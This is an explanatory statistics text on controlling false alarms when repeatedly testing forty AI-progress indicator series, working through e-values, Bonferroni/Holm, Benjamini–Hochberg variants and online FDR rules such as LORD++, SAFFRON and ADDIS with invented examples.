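This result requires the same factor to cover every level, however strict, and a short history can badly violate that requirement. Suppose the team in the chip example estimated the growth of 0.10 and the scatter of 0.05 from eight quarterly changes but treats both as exact. If the changes follow a bell curve, the team's one-sided tests behave as follows.

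| Intended test level | Actual false alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.2% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 50 |

The error is modest at 5% but very large at the strict levels that corrections for many tests usually use. Here the team can fix the p-value by widening the forecast error by a factor of √(1 + 1/8) and replacing the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails. This raises the p-value for the surprising quarter from 0.014 to 0.038.

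Revisions are harder to handle with a formula. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems that had affected earlier scores. The June 2026 revision corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. A team that fits its trend to the old scores and tests a new score against it may detect the revision. The team should save each release as published and start a new series when the benchmark changes, as with the reworded Census question.

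Treating a trend estimated from few points as exact violates the validity condition, and using data that the publisher later revises can violate it too. Corrections for multiple testing do not fix this, because they change the test levels, not the faulty p-values.

### Evidence that survives repeated looks

Even a correct p-value for the no-change hypothesis is valid for only one look at the data. Suppose a team recalculates an ordinary two-sided p-value from all the data so far each time a reading arrives, and raises an alarm whenever it is 0.05 or less. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm is 5% at the first look, about 19% within ten looks and about 25% within twenty. This chance grows more slowly than with separate monthly tests because successive looks share most of their data, but a false alarm is certain if the team keeps looking indefinitely.

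An *anytime-valid p-value* solves this problem for a single series. It is a sequence of p-values, one for each amount of data. For any stopping time, the probability that the p-value is at or below x when the team stops is at most x.

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, here that nothing has changed. Larger values are stronger evidence. When the null hypothesis is true, the expected value of an e-value is at most one. The chance that it reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, since otherwise its expected value would exceed one.

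The simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability (strictly, the density) of the reading under a specific alternative divided by its probability under the null hypothesis. For the invented chip series, let the null hypothesis be growth of 0.10 a quarter and the alternative 0.15, with the same standard deviation of 0.05. If a reading is s standard deviations above the null forecast, the ratio works out as

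e = exp(s − ½).

Averaging this ratio under the null hypothesis means weighting each possible reading by its null probability. This cancels the denominator and leaves the alternative's probabilities, which add up to one.

For the surprising quarter, s is 2.2 and e is 5.5. If there has been no change, this general bound puts the chance of an e-value that large at no more than 1/5.5, or 0.18. The p-value is 0.014, so the e-value is clearly the weaker tool on a single reading. Its advantage is that the team can accumulate evidence by multiplying e-values from successive readings, as long as each has an expected value of at most one given everything before it. Suppose monitoring began with that quarter, on a date fixed in advance, and three more readings follow.

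| Quarter | Growth | s | One-sided p-value | e-value | Running product | Anytime-valid p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 2.2 | 0.014 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.165 | 1.3 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.180 | 1.6 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 33.1 | 0.03 |

The anytime-valid p-value is one divided by the highest running product so far. Under Ville's inequality, the product has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 on an unchanged series, so the team can raise an alarm at that level in the fourth quarter no matter how often it has looked. The date of the first reading has to be fixed beforehand. The guarantee doesn't apply if the team starts multiplying only when it sees a striking quarter, because the team has then selected its evidence.

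The alternative of 0.15 is a guess, but a wrong guess only makes the test slower to detect a break. The team can also average several likelihood ratios, because an average of e-values is an e-value. Averaging the ratio for growth of 0.15 with the one for 0.05 covers both directions, but it lowers the first quarter's e-value from 5.5 to 2.8.

Misestimating the size of the forecast error does more damage. If the true scatter is 0.06 instead of the assumed 0.05, each e-value averages 1.25 when nothing has changed, and the expected product after twenty quarters is about 80 instead of 1. E-values allow repeated looks at the data, but like p-values, they need a valid forecast.

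A running product is also slow to detect a late break. After twenty quarters without a change, a typical product has shrunk to about 1/22,000. If growth then rises to 0.15, the product takes about twenty more quarters to return to one and another six to reach 20. Methods designed for monitoring, such as CUSUM, Shiryaev–Roberts and e-detectors, avoid most of this delay by allowing for a break at any date.

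## Correcting one month's readings together: Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

At the end of each month, the forty-series team has forty new p-values and must decide which of them justify an alarm. Because all forty are available at once, the team can consider them together when choosing the test levels. The standard rules for doing this differ in which error rate they limit and in what they assume about how the series move together.

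In a hypothetical month, the seven smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.0080, 0.0091, 0.0110, 0.021 and 0.034, and the other 33 are above 0.10. An uncorrected test at the 5% level raises seven alarms, some of which may well be false. The team wants to keep its error rate within a target, α, of 10%.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The Bonferroni correction limits FWER, the probability of at least one false alarm. The team divides α by the number of tests, K, and raises an alarm for every p-value at or below α/K. Here α/K is 0.10/40, or 0.0025, and the team raises two alarms.

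The Bonferroni correction relies on the union bound, which says that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Each unchanged series has at most a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and there are at most forty such series, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%. The same sum gives the expected number of false alarms, so Bonferroni also keeps that number, the per-family error rate, to at most 0.10.

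This argument holds however the series are related. If all forty are unchanged and independent, the true chance of a false alarm is 9.5%, just under the 10% bound. That chance falls to only 0.25% if they all move identically, which makes the correction far stricter than it needs to be.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, found a way to loosen the later tests without weakening the limit on FWER:

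1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), the next with α/(K − 2), and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its level, and raise an alarm for every p-value before it.

To see why this is safe, suppose K₀ of the K series are unchanged. Holm's rule can raise at most K − K₀ true alarms before its first false one, so the level at the first false alarm is at most α/K₀. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the K₀ unchanged series to have a p-value at or below α/K₀. By the union bound, the chance of that is at most α.

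Holm's levels are never lower than Bonferroni's, so the team loses no alarms by switching. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, urged public health researchers to switch for this reason. But the gain is small when alarms are few. In the example month, the third p-value, 0.0080, is above Holm's third level of 0.10/38, or 0.0026, so Holm also raises two alarms.

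AI indicators come out on different days of the month. Bonferroni lets the team test each one on the day it appears, because its level doesn't depend on the other readings. Holm's rule and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule below need all forty p-values, but both raise an alarm for any p-value at or below α/K, whatever the others are. The team can therefore report those alarms at once and leave only the borderline readings for the end of the month.

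### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, introduced both FDR and a rule that limits it. The rule, usually shortened to BH, has four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the i-th smallest the level i × α/K. Here the levels are 0.0025, 0.0050, 0.0075 and so on.
3. Find the largest i for which the p-value is at or below its level.
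4. Raise an alarm for that p-value and for every smaller one.

The table applies the rule to the example month. It also shows Holm's levels and those of the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule (BY), a stricter version of BH. The last column gives the estimated share of alarms that would be false if the team used that row's p-value as its single test level.

| Rank | p-value | Holm level | BH level | BY level | Estimated false share |
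|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 | 0.0012 | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.0080 | 0.0026 | 0.0075 | 0.0018 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.0091 | 0.0027 | 0.0100 | 0.0023 | 9.1% |
| 5 | 0.0110 | 0.0028 | 0.0125 | 0.0029 | 8.8% |
| 6 | 0.0210 | 0.0029 | 0.0150 | 0.0035 | 14.0% |
| 7 | 0.0340 | 0.0029 | 0.0175 | 0.0041 | 19.4% |

The fifth p-value is the last one below its BH level, so BH raises five alarms. One of them is for the third reading, even though its p-value of 0.0080 is above its level of 0.0075, because only the largest i matters in step 3. An analyst who works down the list and stops at the first failure, as Holm's rule requires, would wrongly raise only two alarms.

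The estimated false share explains why the third reading gets in. If the team tests every series at level t, it can expect at most K × t false alarms. Dividing that by the number of alarms it actually gets gives an estimate of the false share:

estimated false share = (number of tests × test level) / number of alarms.

For the uncorrected 5% test, this estimate is 40 × 0.05 / 7, or 29%. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their rule amounts to picking the test level that gives the most alarms while keeping the estimate at or below the target. At 0.0080 the estimate is 10.7%, slightly above the target. Raising the level to 0.0110 adds two alarms but little to the expected number of false ones, so the estimate falls to 8.8%. Including the sixth reading would raise it to 14%.

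The estimate alone doesn't prove that BH limits FDR, because the rule picks the test level after seeing the p-values. If the series are independent, a short argument proves it. Take one unchanged series, and let r be the number of alarms BH would raise if that series' p-value were zero. BH raises an alarm for the series exactly when its actual p-value is at most r × α/K, and the total number of alarms is then r. Since r depends only on the *other* series, the chance of this false alarm is at most r × α/K. The alarm adds 1/r to the share of alarms that are false, so on average the series contributes at most α/K. Adding up the K₀ unchanged series gives an FDR of at most α × K₀/K. With 38 of the 40 series unchanged, that is 9.5%.

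Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference between the two rules with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial compared 15 outcomes in one group of tests, and the investigators reported lower mortality with one treatment based on a p-value of 0.0095. At a 5% target, Bonferroni's level is 0.0033, which leaves three findings and excludes mortality. Mortality has the fourth-smallest p-value, for which BH sets a level of 0.0133, so BH counts it as a finding.

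Under BH, unlike Bonferroni, whether a reading raises an alarm depends on the other readings' p-values. If the fourth and fifth readings of the example month had been ordinary, the third would not have raised an alarm. If the team added twelve series that had obviously broken, with p-values near zero, all seven of the original readings would raise alarms, including the one at 0.034. A team using BH should therefore settle its list of series before the readings come in and leave out any series whose break is already common knowledge.

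The same caution applies to software that reports an *FDR-adjusted p-value*, the lowest target at which a reading would raise an alarm. This value is 0.088 for each of the third, fourth and fifth readings. Goeman (2026), in *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure*, warns that it describes a reading together with the rest of the list, so it isn't the chance that this particular alarm is false.

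### When the series are not independent

Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that BH also keeps the same limit under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, when the p-value of an unchanged series is higher, the other p-values must not tend to be lower. AI series may not always meet this condition.

Benjamini and Yekutieli gave the BY rule for every other kind of dependence. It is BH with α divided by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K. For forty tests the sum is 4.28, so the team runs BH at 2.3% instead of 10%, which leaves two alarms in the example month.

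Without this correction, the FDR of BH at a 10% target could in theory reach 43%. That figure is probably much too pessimistic for a real dashboard. Benjamini and Yekutieli say the corresponding worst case for FWER arises from a form of dependence that is bizarre and rare in practice. *Revisiting dependence in multiple testing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BY as often overly conservative.

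BY also suits a team that expects few alarms poorly, because its level for the first alarm is 0.0006, far below Bonferroni's 0.0025. With forty series, BY's levels don't pass 0.0025 until the fifth alarm, so whenever BY raises four alarms or fewer, Bonferroni raises all of them too. Bonferroni also tolerates any dependence, and it limits FWER, which is never smaller than FDR. Unless the team expects five or more alarms in a single month, Holm's rule is therefore the better choice.

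### e-BH, the version for e-values

With e-values, the team can drop the assumption about dependence without paying for it in this way. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed the e-BH rule:

1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest r for which the r-th e-value is at least K/(αr).
3. Raise an alarm for the r largest.

With forty series and a 10% target, a single alarm needs an e-value of at least 400, two alarms need at least 200 each, and five need at least 80 each.

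To prove this, suppose the rule raises r alarms. Each false alarm adds 1/r to the share of alarms that are false. Its e-value is at least K/(αr), so 1/r is at most α/K times that e-value. An unchanged series has an average e-value of at most one, so it adds at most α/K to the false share on average. Even if all forty series are unchanged, the average false share is therefore at most α. This holds however the series are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

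The drawback of e-BH is its high thresholds. In the invented chip example, four quarters of faster growth produced a running product of 33.1, enough for an alarm at the 5% level if the team watches only that series. On the forty-series dashboard, e-BH would accept 33.1 only if at least twelve other series had e-values as large.

Converting p-values into e-values doesn't help. Wang and Ramdas give 1/√p − 1 as one valid conversion, which turns the two smallest p-values of the example month into 49 and 29. No reading comes near its threshold, so e-BH raises no alarms where BH raises five. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically be no more powerful than BH when e-values can only be obtained from p-values. e-BH is better suited to evidence that starts out as an e-value, such as likelihood ratios that the team multiplies together over many readings.

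e-BH has two other advantages for a monitoring team. One is that small errors in the e-values do limited damage. If the e-values of unchanged series average up to 1.25 instead of 1, as in the earlier example of a misjudged forecast error, a 10% limit on FDR becomes 12.5%. (In a running product, the error still compounds.)

E-values also let the team choose which alarms to publish. According to the review *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), the limit holds for *any* set of r series whose e-values all exceed K/(αr), so the team can leave out an uninteresting alarm if the rest still clear the higher threshold for a shorter list. For p-values, Wang and Ramdas cite a result that raises the limit from 10% to about 33% if the team can publish any set of r readings with p-values at or below r × α/K.

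Recent work has modified several of these rules to raise more alarms. Goeman's closed BH never raises fewer alarms than BH, and *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) improves BY and e-BH in the same way. *Improved E-Value Thresholds with Applications to Multiple and Sequential Testing* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lowers the e-value thresholds when the distribution of e-values on unchanged series is known to be smooth. On a standard dataset of 34 tests with a 10% target, closed BH makes 15 discoveries and BH makes 12. Closed BH adds no alarms in the example month, because with forty tests its gains hardly begin before the seventh alarm.

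### Why the team can't just run BH every month

BH limits FDR within one month, but running it every month at the same 10% does not limit FDR to 10% over the year.

The problem arises in months when nothing breaks. Every alarm is then false, so FDR equals the chance of any alarm, which is exactly 10% under BH for independent series. Over ten such months, the team can expect nine with no alarms and one with only false alarms. The nine months without alarms bring the monthly average down to 10%, but the year's list still includes every false alarm from the tenth.

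In a year when no series breaks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. This is also the year's FDR, because every alarm is false. Suppose instead that two series break, in different months. Even if BH detects both breaks and raises no false alarms in those two months, each of the other ten months has a 10% chance of at least one. If b of those ten months have false alarms, the share of the year's alarms that are false is at least b/(b + 2), which averages 27%.

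Assuming that every break is detected is too optimistic, though. If the readings follow a bell curve and a test at level 0.05 catches a break 80% of the time, a test at level 0.0025 catches it only about 40% of the time. With that detection rate, the year's FDR is close to half.

Benjamini and Yekutieli list as an advantage of FDR that a limit on it in each of several families of tests also holds for all of them together, provided the families are large and do not consist only of true null hypotheses. This condition is often reasonable in genomics, where a single experiment may turn up thousands of real effects. A dashboard with two breaks a year violates it in at least ten months out of twelve, because all the null hypotheses in those months are true.

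Simulations show the same pattern. *The Power of Batching in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Zrnic, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) split 3,000 tests into batches of 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran BH on each at 5%. The overall FDR could be much higher than 5%. *Online FDR Control for RNAseq Data* (Liou, Hornburg and Robertson, 2022) simulated 50 batches of 10,000 genes each. Running BH separately on each batch kept FDR to the target when real effects were common, but the share of false discoveries varied widely and exceeded the target when a tenth of the genes or fewer had a real effect.

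The team could instead pool all its p-values since monitoring began and run BH on them each month. The correction then includes the tests from quiet months, which solves the first problem. But p-values from a later month can now overturn an earlier decision.

Suppose the month after the example month has forty p-values, all above 0.10. The pool now has 80 tests, so every BH level halves. The third, fourth and fifth readings no longer qualify, and the team has to withdraw three of its five alarms although nothing about those series has changed. If the following months are just as quiet, the team will have withdrawn all five alarms by the seventh month. If the second month instead had a dozen p-values near zero, the team would raise a belated alarm for the first month's 0.021.

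Liou and colleagues found such reversals in real data from three mouse experiments at the drug company Merck. BH at a 5% target flagged 3,469 genes in the first experiment. When the researchers added the p-values from the second experiment, BH no longer flagged 400 of those genes.

Whether these changing decisions matter depends on what the team does with an alarm. A private watch list can change every month, but readers may already have acted on a published warning. The 10% limit also covers only the list on a given date, not all the warnings the team has ever issued. Robertson and colleagues give such changes as a reason to use online methods, which decide each test once.

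Splitting the target in advance would fix both problems for a year. The year's false share is never more than the sum of the monthly ones, so twelve BH runs at 0.10/12, or 0.83%, keep the year's FDR at or below 10% without revising earlier decisions. But the level for the smallest p-value is then 0.0002, and the example month produces no alarms, not even for the reading at 0.0004. The twelve runs also use up the whole 10% by December, whereas rules built for an unending stream of tests can regain some of it with each alarm.

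## Spending and earning back an error budget: alpha-investing and LORD

With *alpha-spending*, a team can divide an error budget α among its tests without knowing how many there will be. The team chooses weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that shrink fast enough to add up to one, and runs test t at level α × γₜ. The levels never add up to more than α, so by the union bound the chance of even one false alarm is at most α, however long monitoring lasts and however the series are related.

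One convenient choice is γₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Each weight equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), so the first t weights add up to 1 − 1/(t + 1). With a target of 10%, the levels start at 0.05, 0.017 and 0.0083. The level falls to 0.00006 by the fortieth test, at the end of the forty-series team's first month, and to 0.0000004 by the end of the year. At that year-end level, a break that a test at the 5% level would catch 80% of the time has about a 1% chance of raising an alarm.

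The weights can fall more slowly, but they must still approach zero because the list is endless and its total is finite. If the team knew it would stop after 480 tests, it could run each at 0.10/480, or about 0.0002, and catch such a break about one time in six.

Alpha-spending never gets any of its budget back, because it limits the chance of *any* false alarm, and a true alarm doesn't make a false one more acceptable. By contrast, a 10% limit on the share of alarms that are false allows one false alarm for every nine true ones.

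### Alpha-investing as a ledger

Foster and Stine (2008) turned this into a procedure in *Alpha-Investing*. The team tracks its *alpha-wealth*, the error budget left for future tests. Before each test, it picks a level a small enough that this wealth cannot fall below zero. The wealth falls by a/(1 − a) if the test raises no alarm and rises by up to α if it does.

The ledger below is invented. The target is 10%, the opening balance is 0.09 and the payout is 0.10.

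| Test | Wealth before | Level | p-value | Change | Wealth after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0900 | 0.02 | 0.31 | −0.0204 | 0.0696 |
| 2 | 0.0696 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.0204 | 0.0492 |
| 3 | 0.0492 | 0.02 | 0.55 | −0.0204 | 0.0288 |
| 4 | 0.0288 | 0.02 | 0.004 | +0.1000 | 0.1288 |
| 5 | 0.1288 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −0.0417 | 0.0871 |

If the fourth test had not raised an alarm, the team would have had 0.0084 left, too little for another test at 0.02. Because it did, the team can double the level of the fifth test.

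The payout is justified by the error rate that alpha-investing limits, a version of marginal FDR. With V for false alarms, R for all alarms and E for an average, the guarantee is

E[V] ≤ α × (E[R] + η),

where η is a constant, usually 1 − α. Each alarm raises the permitted average number of false alarms by α, so α is also the most that an alarm can earn.

Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, prove the guarantee by following one quantity through the ledger:

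surplus = α × (R + η) − V − wealth.

The surplus starts at zero because the opening wealth is α × η, here 0.10 × 0.9. Suppose the team tests an unchanged series at level a. With probability 1 − a there is no alarm, so wealth falls by a/(1 − a) and the surplus rises by the same amount. With probability a there is a false alarm, which lowers the surplus by 1. The alarm also raises both the permitted number of false alarms and the wealth by α, but these two increases cancel out in the surplus. The average change in the surplus is therefore (1 − a) × a/(1 − a) − a, which is zero. If the series has changed, the surplus rises when the test misses the break and stays the same when the test detects it.

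The average surplus therefore never drops below zero. Since wealth can't be negative either, the guarantee follows. The calculation also explains why the deduction from wealth is a/(1 − a), which is exactly the amount that keeps the average surplus the same after a test of an unchanged series.

If no indicator ever changes, every alarm is false, and with η = 1 − α the guarantee reduces to E[V] ≤ α. The team in the example would then expect at most 0.10 false alarms over the life of the dashboard.

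This is still weaker than a limit on FDR itself, as the earlier example of quiet and busy years showed. Foster and Stine acknowledge this in their abstract.

The amount deducted from the error budget also rises steeply at high test levels, from 1 for a test at level 0.5 to 9 for a test at level 0.9. Javanmard and Montanari found that alpha-investing lost power in simulations with many real effects, because after a long run of alarms the levels approached 1 and the rule could effectively stop.

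### Trading the level against the payout

Aharoni and Rosset generalized the ledger by letting the team choose three numbers for each test: the level a, the price φ, and the payout ψ for an alarm. In their version the team pays the price whether or not there is an alarm:

wealth after = wealth before − φ + (ψ if there is an alarm).

The team can't spend more than it has, and the payout can't exceed the smaller of two caps:

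φ/a + α − 1 and φ/ρ + α,

where ρ is the highest probability with which the test could catch a real break, often 1. Both caps come from the surplus. On an unchanged series, the average change in the surplus is φ − a(ψ + 1 − α), and the first cap keeps this from being negative. The second does the same for a series that has changed.

With a price of 0.02, a target of 10% and ρ = 1, a team can choose among these combinations:

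| Level | Largest payout | Rule that makes this choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0196 | 0.12 | Alpha-investing |
| 0.0200 | 0.10 | Rules with a price equal to the level, such as LORD |
| 0.0222 | 0 | Alpha-spending |

The 0.12 is the usual payout of 0.10 plus a refund of the amount spent on the test. Alpha-spending gives up the whole payout for a level only 13% higher. That is a bad trade for anyone who plans to keep testing, unless alarms are so rare that the payout hardly matters.

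Lowering the test level below 0.0196 gains nothing when ρ is 1, because the payout is already at its second cap. But if the test would miss even the largest plausible break half the time, ρ is 0.5 and the team can test at level 0.0192 with a payout of 0.14. Aharoni and Rosset chose the point where the two caps meet, and in their simulations this was significantly more powerful than ordinary alpha-investing in a range of realistic scenarios. They leave open how much to spend on each test.

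### LORD and LORD++

Javanmard and Montanari's LORD (short for "levels based on recent discovery") specifies how to spend the error budget. Each test subtracts exactly its significance level from the budget. Each alarm adds a fixed amount, which a list of weights spreads over the tests that follow.

Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory*, show that a rule of this type follows from one requirement, without any ledger. The requirement uses the same kind of estimate as Benjamini–Hochberg. When every test has its own level, the estimate becomes

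estimated false share = sum of levels so far / alarms so far,

with the divisor set to one when there are no alarms. The rule must keep this estimate at or below α after every test. The levels can therefore add up to α while there are no alarms or one alarm, to 2α once there are two, to 3α once there are three, and so on.

The first alarm earns less than the others because it doesn't change the divisor, which is one both before and after it. Its earnings and the initial wealth w₀ together can't exceed α, so it can earn at most α − w₀. Every later alarm raises the divisor by one and can earn the full α.

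Ramdas and colleagues call the resulting rule LORD++. If τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on are the numbers of the tests that raised alarms, the level of test t is

αₜ = w₀ γₜ + (α − w₀) γₜ₋τ₁ + α (γₜ₋τ₂ + γₜ₋τ₃ + …),

counting only alarms before test t. The initial wealth and every payout thus follow the same schedule of weights, each starting when the money comes in.

The next table applies the formula with a target of 0.10, an initial wealth of 0.05 and the weights 1/(t(t + 1)). Tests 4 and 7 raise alarms.

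| Test | Level | Alarm | Sum of levels | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.0083 | | 0.033 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 0.0042 | | 0.038 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.0025 | yes | 0.040 | 4.0% |
| 5 | 0.0267 | | 0.067 | 6.7% |
| 6 | 0.0095 | | 0.076 | 7.6% |
| 7 | 0.0051 | yes | 0.081 | 4.1% |
| 8 | 0.0532 | | 0.134 | 6.7% |
| 9 | 0.0189 | | 0.153 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.0100 | | 0.163 | 8.2% |

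Without the alarm at test 4, the level of test 5 would have been 0.0017. The alarm adds 0.025, half of the error budget it earns back, which raises the level to 0.0267. The second alarm earns back twice as much, and test 8 runs at 0.0532, which is looser than an uncorrected test at the 5% level. The estimated share of false alarms stays below 10% throughout.

The original LORD added α − w₀ to the error budget after every alarm. Javanmard and Montanari had presented a choice between adding α, which gives more power but guarantees control only of weaker measures such as marginal FDR, and adding α − w₀, which guarantees control of FDR itself. Ramdas and colleagues proved that only the first addition has to be reduced to α − w₀, and later ones can be α. After ten alarms in this example, the total received, including the initial wealth, would be 0.55 under the original rule and 1 under LORD++.

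The proof starts like the one for Benjamini–Hochberg. Let r again be the number of alarms if one unchanged series had a p-value of zero. If the p-values are independent and the team tests that series at level a, the series adds at most a/r to the false share on average. The actual number of alarms is never more than r, because under LORD++ an extra alarm can only raise later levels. So, on average, the series adds no more than a divided by the actual number of alarms. Adding up these bounds over all the tests gives the estimated false share, which the rule keeps at or below α.

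If the p-values are not independent but each is still valid given the earlier alarms, the rule limits only marginal FDR. The average number of false alarms is then at most the average sum of the levels, which is at most α times the average number of alarms (counting zero alarms as one).

Limiting the average share of false alarms still allows a much higher share in individual runs. Javanmard and Montanari simulated 1,000 tests, with real effects in the first 100 and a 5% limit on FDR. In one setup, alpha-investing stayed within the limit on average, but in 13% of runs more than 15% of its alarms were false.

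The weights 1/(t(t + 1)) make the arithmetic easy but spend the wealth very fast, because half of each amount added to it goes to the next test. Javanmard and Montanari proposed weights proportional to log(t)/(t × exp(√log t)), based on an analysis of readings that follow a bell curve. These give about 5% of each amount to the next test, and their weight for the 480th test is about 19 times as large as in the example. They may spend too slowly for a small dashboard, since after 480 tests, a full year for the forty-series team, the plan has spent only about 30% of the initial wealth.

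Teams that collect e-values have their own versions of these rules. *e-GAI* (2025) rebuilds LORD++ and its adaptive relative SAFFRON as e-LORD and e-SAFFRON.

### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ counts the level of every test in its estimate of the false share, including tests of series that have changed, which can't produce false alarms. If half of all series have changed, the estimate is about twice as high as it needs to be. *SAFFRON* (2018) corrects this by estimating how much of the budget was spent on unchanged series.

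The estimate uses a cutoff λ, usually 0.5. An unchanged series has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, while a series with a clear break almost never does. SAFFRON therefore counts only the tests with p-values above the cutoff and scales them up:

estimated false share = sum of levels of tests with p-values above λ / ((1 − λ) × alarms).

Suppose a team tests forty series at the same level and twenty have clearly changed. About ten of the twenty unchanged series have p-values above 0.5. SAFFRON counts each of these twice, so it counts about twenty tests against the error budget, while LORD++ counts all forty. SAFFRON can therefore use levels about twice as high.

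In SAFFRON, a test with a p-value at or below 0.5 uses none of the error budget, and the next test keeps the same weight. In return, SAFFRON starts with only half the initial wealth. With the weights from the LORD++ example, its first test runs at a level of 0.0125 instead of 0.025. The second test also runs at 0.0125 if the first p-value is 0.31, but at 0.0042 if the first p-value is 0.6.

SAFFRON helps little on a dashboard where breaks are rare. In the forty-series example, 478 of a year's 480 tests are of unchanged series, so even a perfect estimate of that share would reduce the amount counted against the error budget by only 0.4%. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this kind of adaptation helps when a substantial fraction of the effects, such as 10% or 20%, are real.

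The SAFFRON framework also corrects alpha-investing, using a version of Foster and Stine's rule in which an extra alarm never lowers a later level. This version limits FDR itself when the p-values are independent. Robertson and colleagues call it "monotone" alpha-investing in their review.

ADDIS deals with p-values that are valid but larger than they need to be, so on an unchanged series they fall below 0.05 much less than 5% of the time. This happens when a team tests only for acceleration and a series is running below its trend, or when the team makes its forecast errors too wide out of caution. It always happens with anytime-valid p-values. Without ADDIS, each such test uses its full share of the error budget even though it had little chance of raising a false alarm.

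Tian and Ramdas proposed a remedy in *ADDIS* (2019), which is roughly to discard every p-value above 0.5, double the rest, and test only those. If p-values on unchanged series are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this changes almost nothing, because half as many tests remain and each p-value is twice as large. But if the unchanged series run half a standard deviation below trend and the team tests only for acceleration, about 69% of their p-values are above 0.5. The remaining 31 in every 100 are doubled, so the correction is about as strict as it would be for 62 ordinary tests instead of 100.

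ADDIS also uses a SAFFRON-style estimate, by default with a cutoff of 0.25, and starts with only a quarter of the initial wealth. Discarding is safe only if the remaining p-values are still valid after doubling. A p-value that is valid overall can fail this condition. For example, a p-value that is 0.3 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 1 becomes 0.6 every time it is kept. A team with discrete data, such as scores on a small benchmark, should check this condition before using ADDIS.

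### How many real effects each rule finds

Robertson and colleagues compared the rules in simulations of 1,000 independent tests with a 5% target, averaging 10,000 repeats for each setting. The share of tests with a real effect ranged from 1% to 90%. Readings for those tests averaged about 3 standard deviations above zero. Readings for the other tests averaged about half a standard deviation below zero, which favors ADDIS. *Power* is the average fraction of real effects that a rule finds.

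The FDR of uncorrected tests at the 5% level peaked at 65% when 1% of the effects were real, and exceeded the 5% target whenever fewer than 30% were real. All the corrected rules kept FDR below 5%.

Alpha-spending detected less than a fifth of the real effects in every setting. LORD++ detected substantially more except when real effects were very rare, and its lead grew as they became more common. But its detection rate was well below Benjamini–Hochberg's throughout. Some of that gap arises because LORD++ has only the p-values received so far when it tests each hypothesis, while Benjamini–Hochberg uses all 1,000.

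SAFFRON found more effects than LORD++ when more than 5% of the effects were real, and more than Benjamini–Hochberg when more than half were. ADDIS outperformed Benjamini–Hochberg once 20% were real. With more than 60% or 70% real effects, ADDIS and SAFFRON found more than even the uncorrected tests. This can happen because the target limits the share of alarms that are false, so when most alarms are true, a rule can test at levels above 5% and still meet the target.

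The low end of this range matters most for AI indicators. Two breaks in 480 tests are a share of 0.4%, below the lowest share in the simulation. Robertson and colleagues warn that online rules may lose their advantage over alpha-spending when tests are few and real effects are rare. They see the largest gains in streams of more than 1,000 tests, a number the forty-series team reaches only in its third year.

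Their largest real dataset shows how much the rules' results can differ on a long stream. The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, which switches off mouse genes one by one and records the effects, produced two sets of 172,328 p-values. One set came from tests of whether a gene affected a trait, and the other from tests of whether the effect differed between males and females.

| Rule | Gene effects found | Sex differences found |
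|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 35,575 | 20,887 |
| SAFFRON | 14,268 | 1,705 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 12,907 | 2,084 |
| ADDIS | 12,558 | 1,713 |
| Monotone alpha-investing | 9,906 | 985 |
| LORD++ | 8,517 | 1,193 |
| Fixed level of 0.0001 | 4,158 | 969 |
| Alpha-spending | 795 | 60 |

Nobody knows which of these findings are true, and the p-values are not independent, so a higher count isn't necessarily better. But the differences are plausible given the simulations. SAFFRON produced 68% more findings than LORD++ where effects were common and 43% more where they were rarer. In the rarer case, the consortium's own fixed level produced about as many findings as LORD++.

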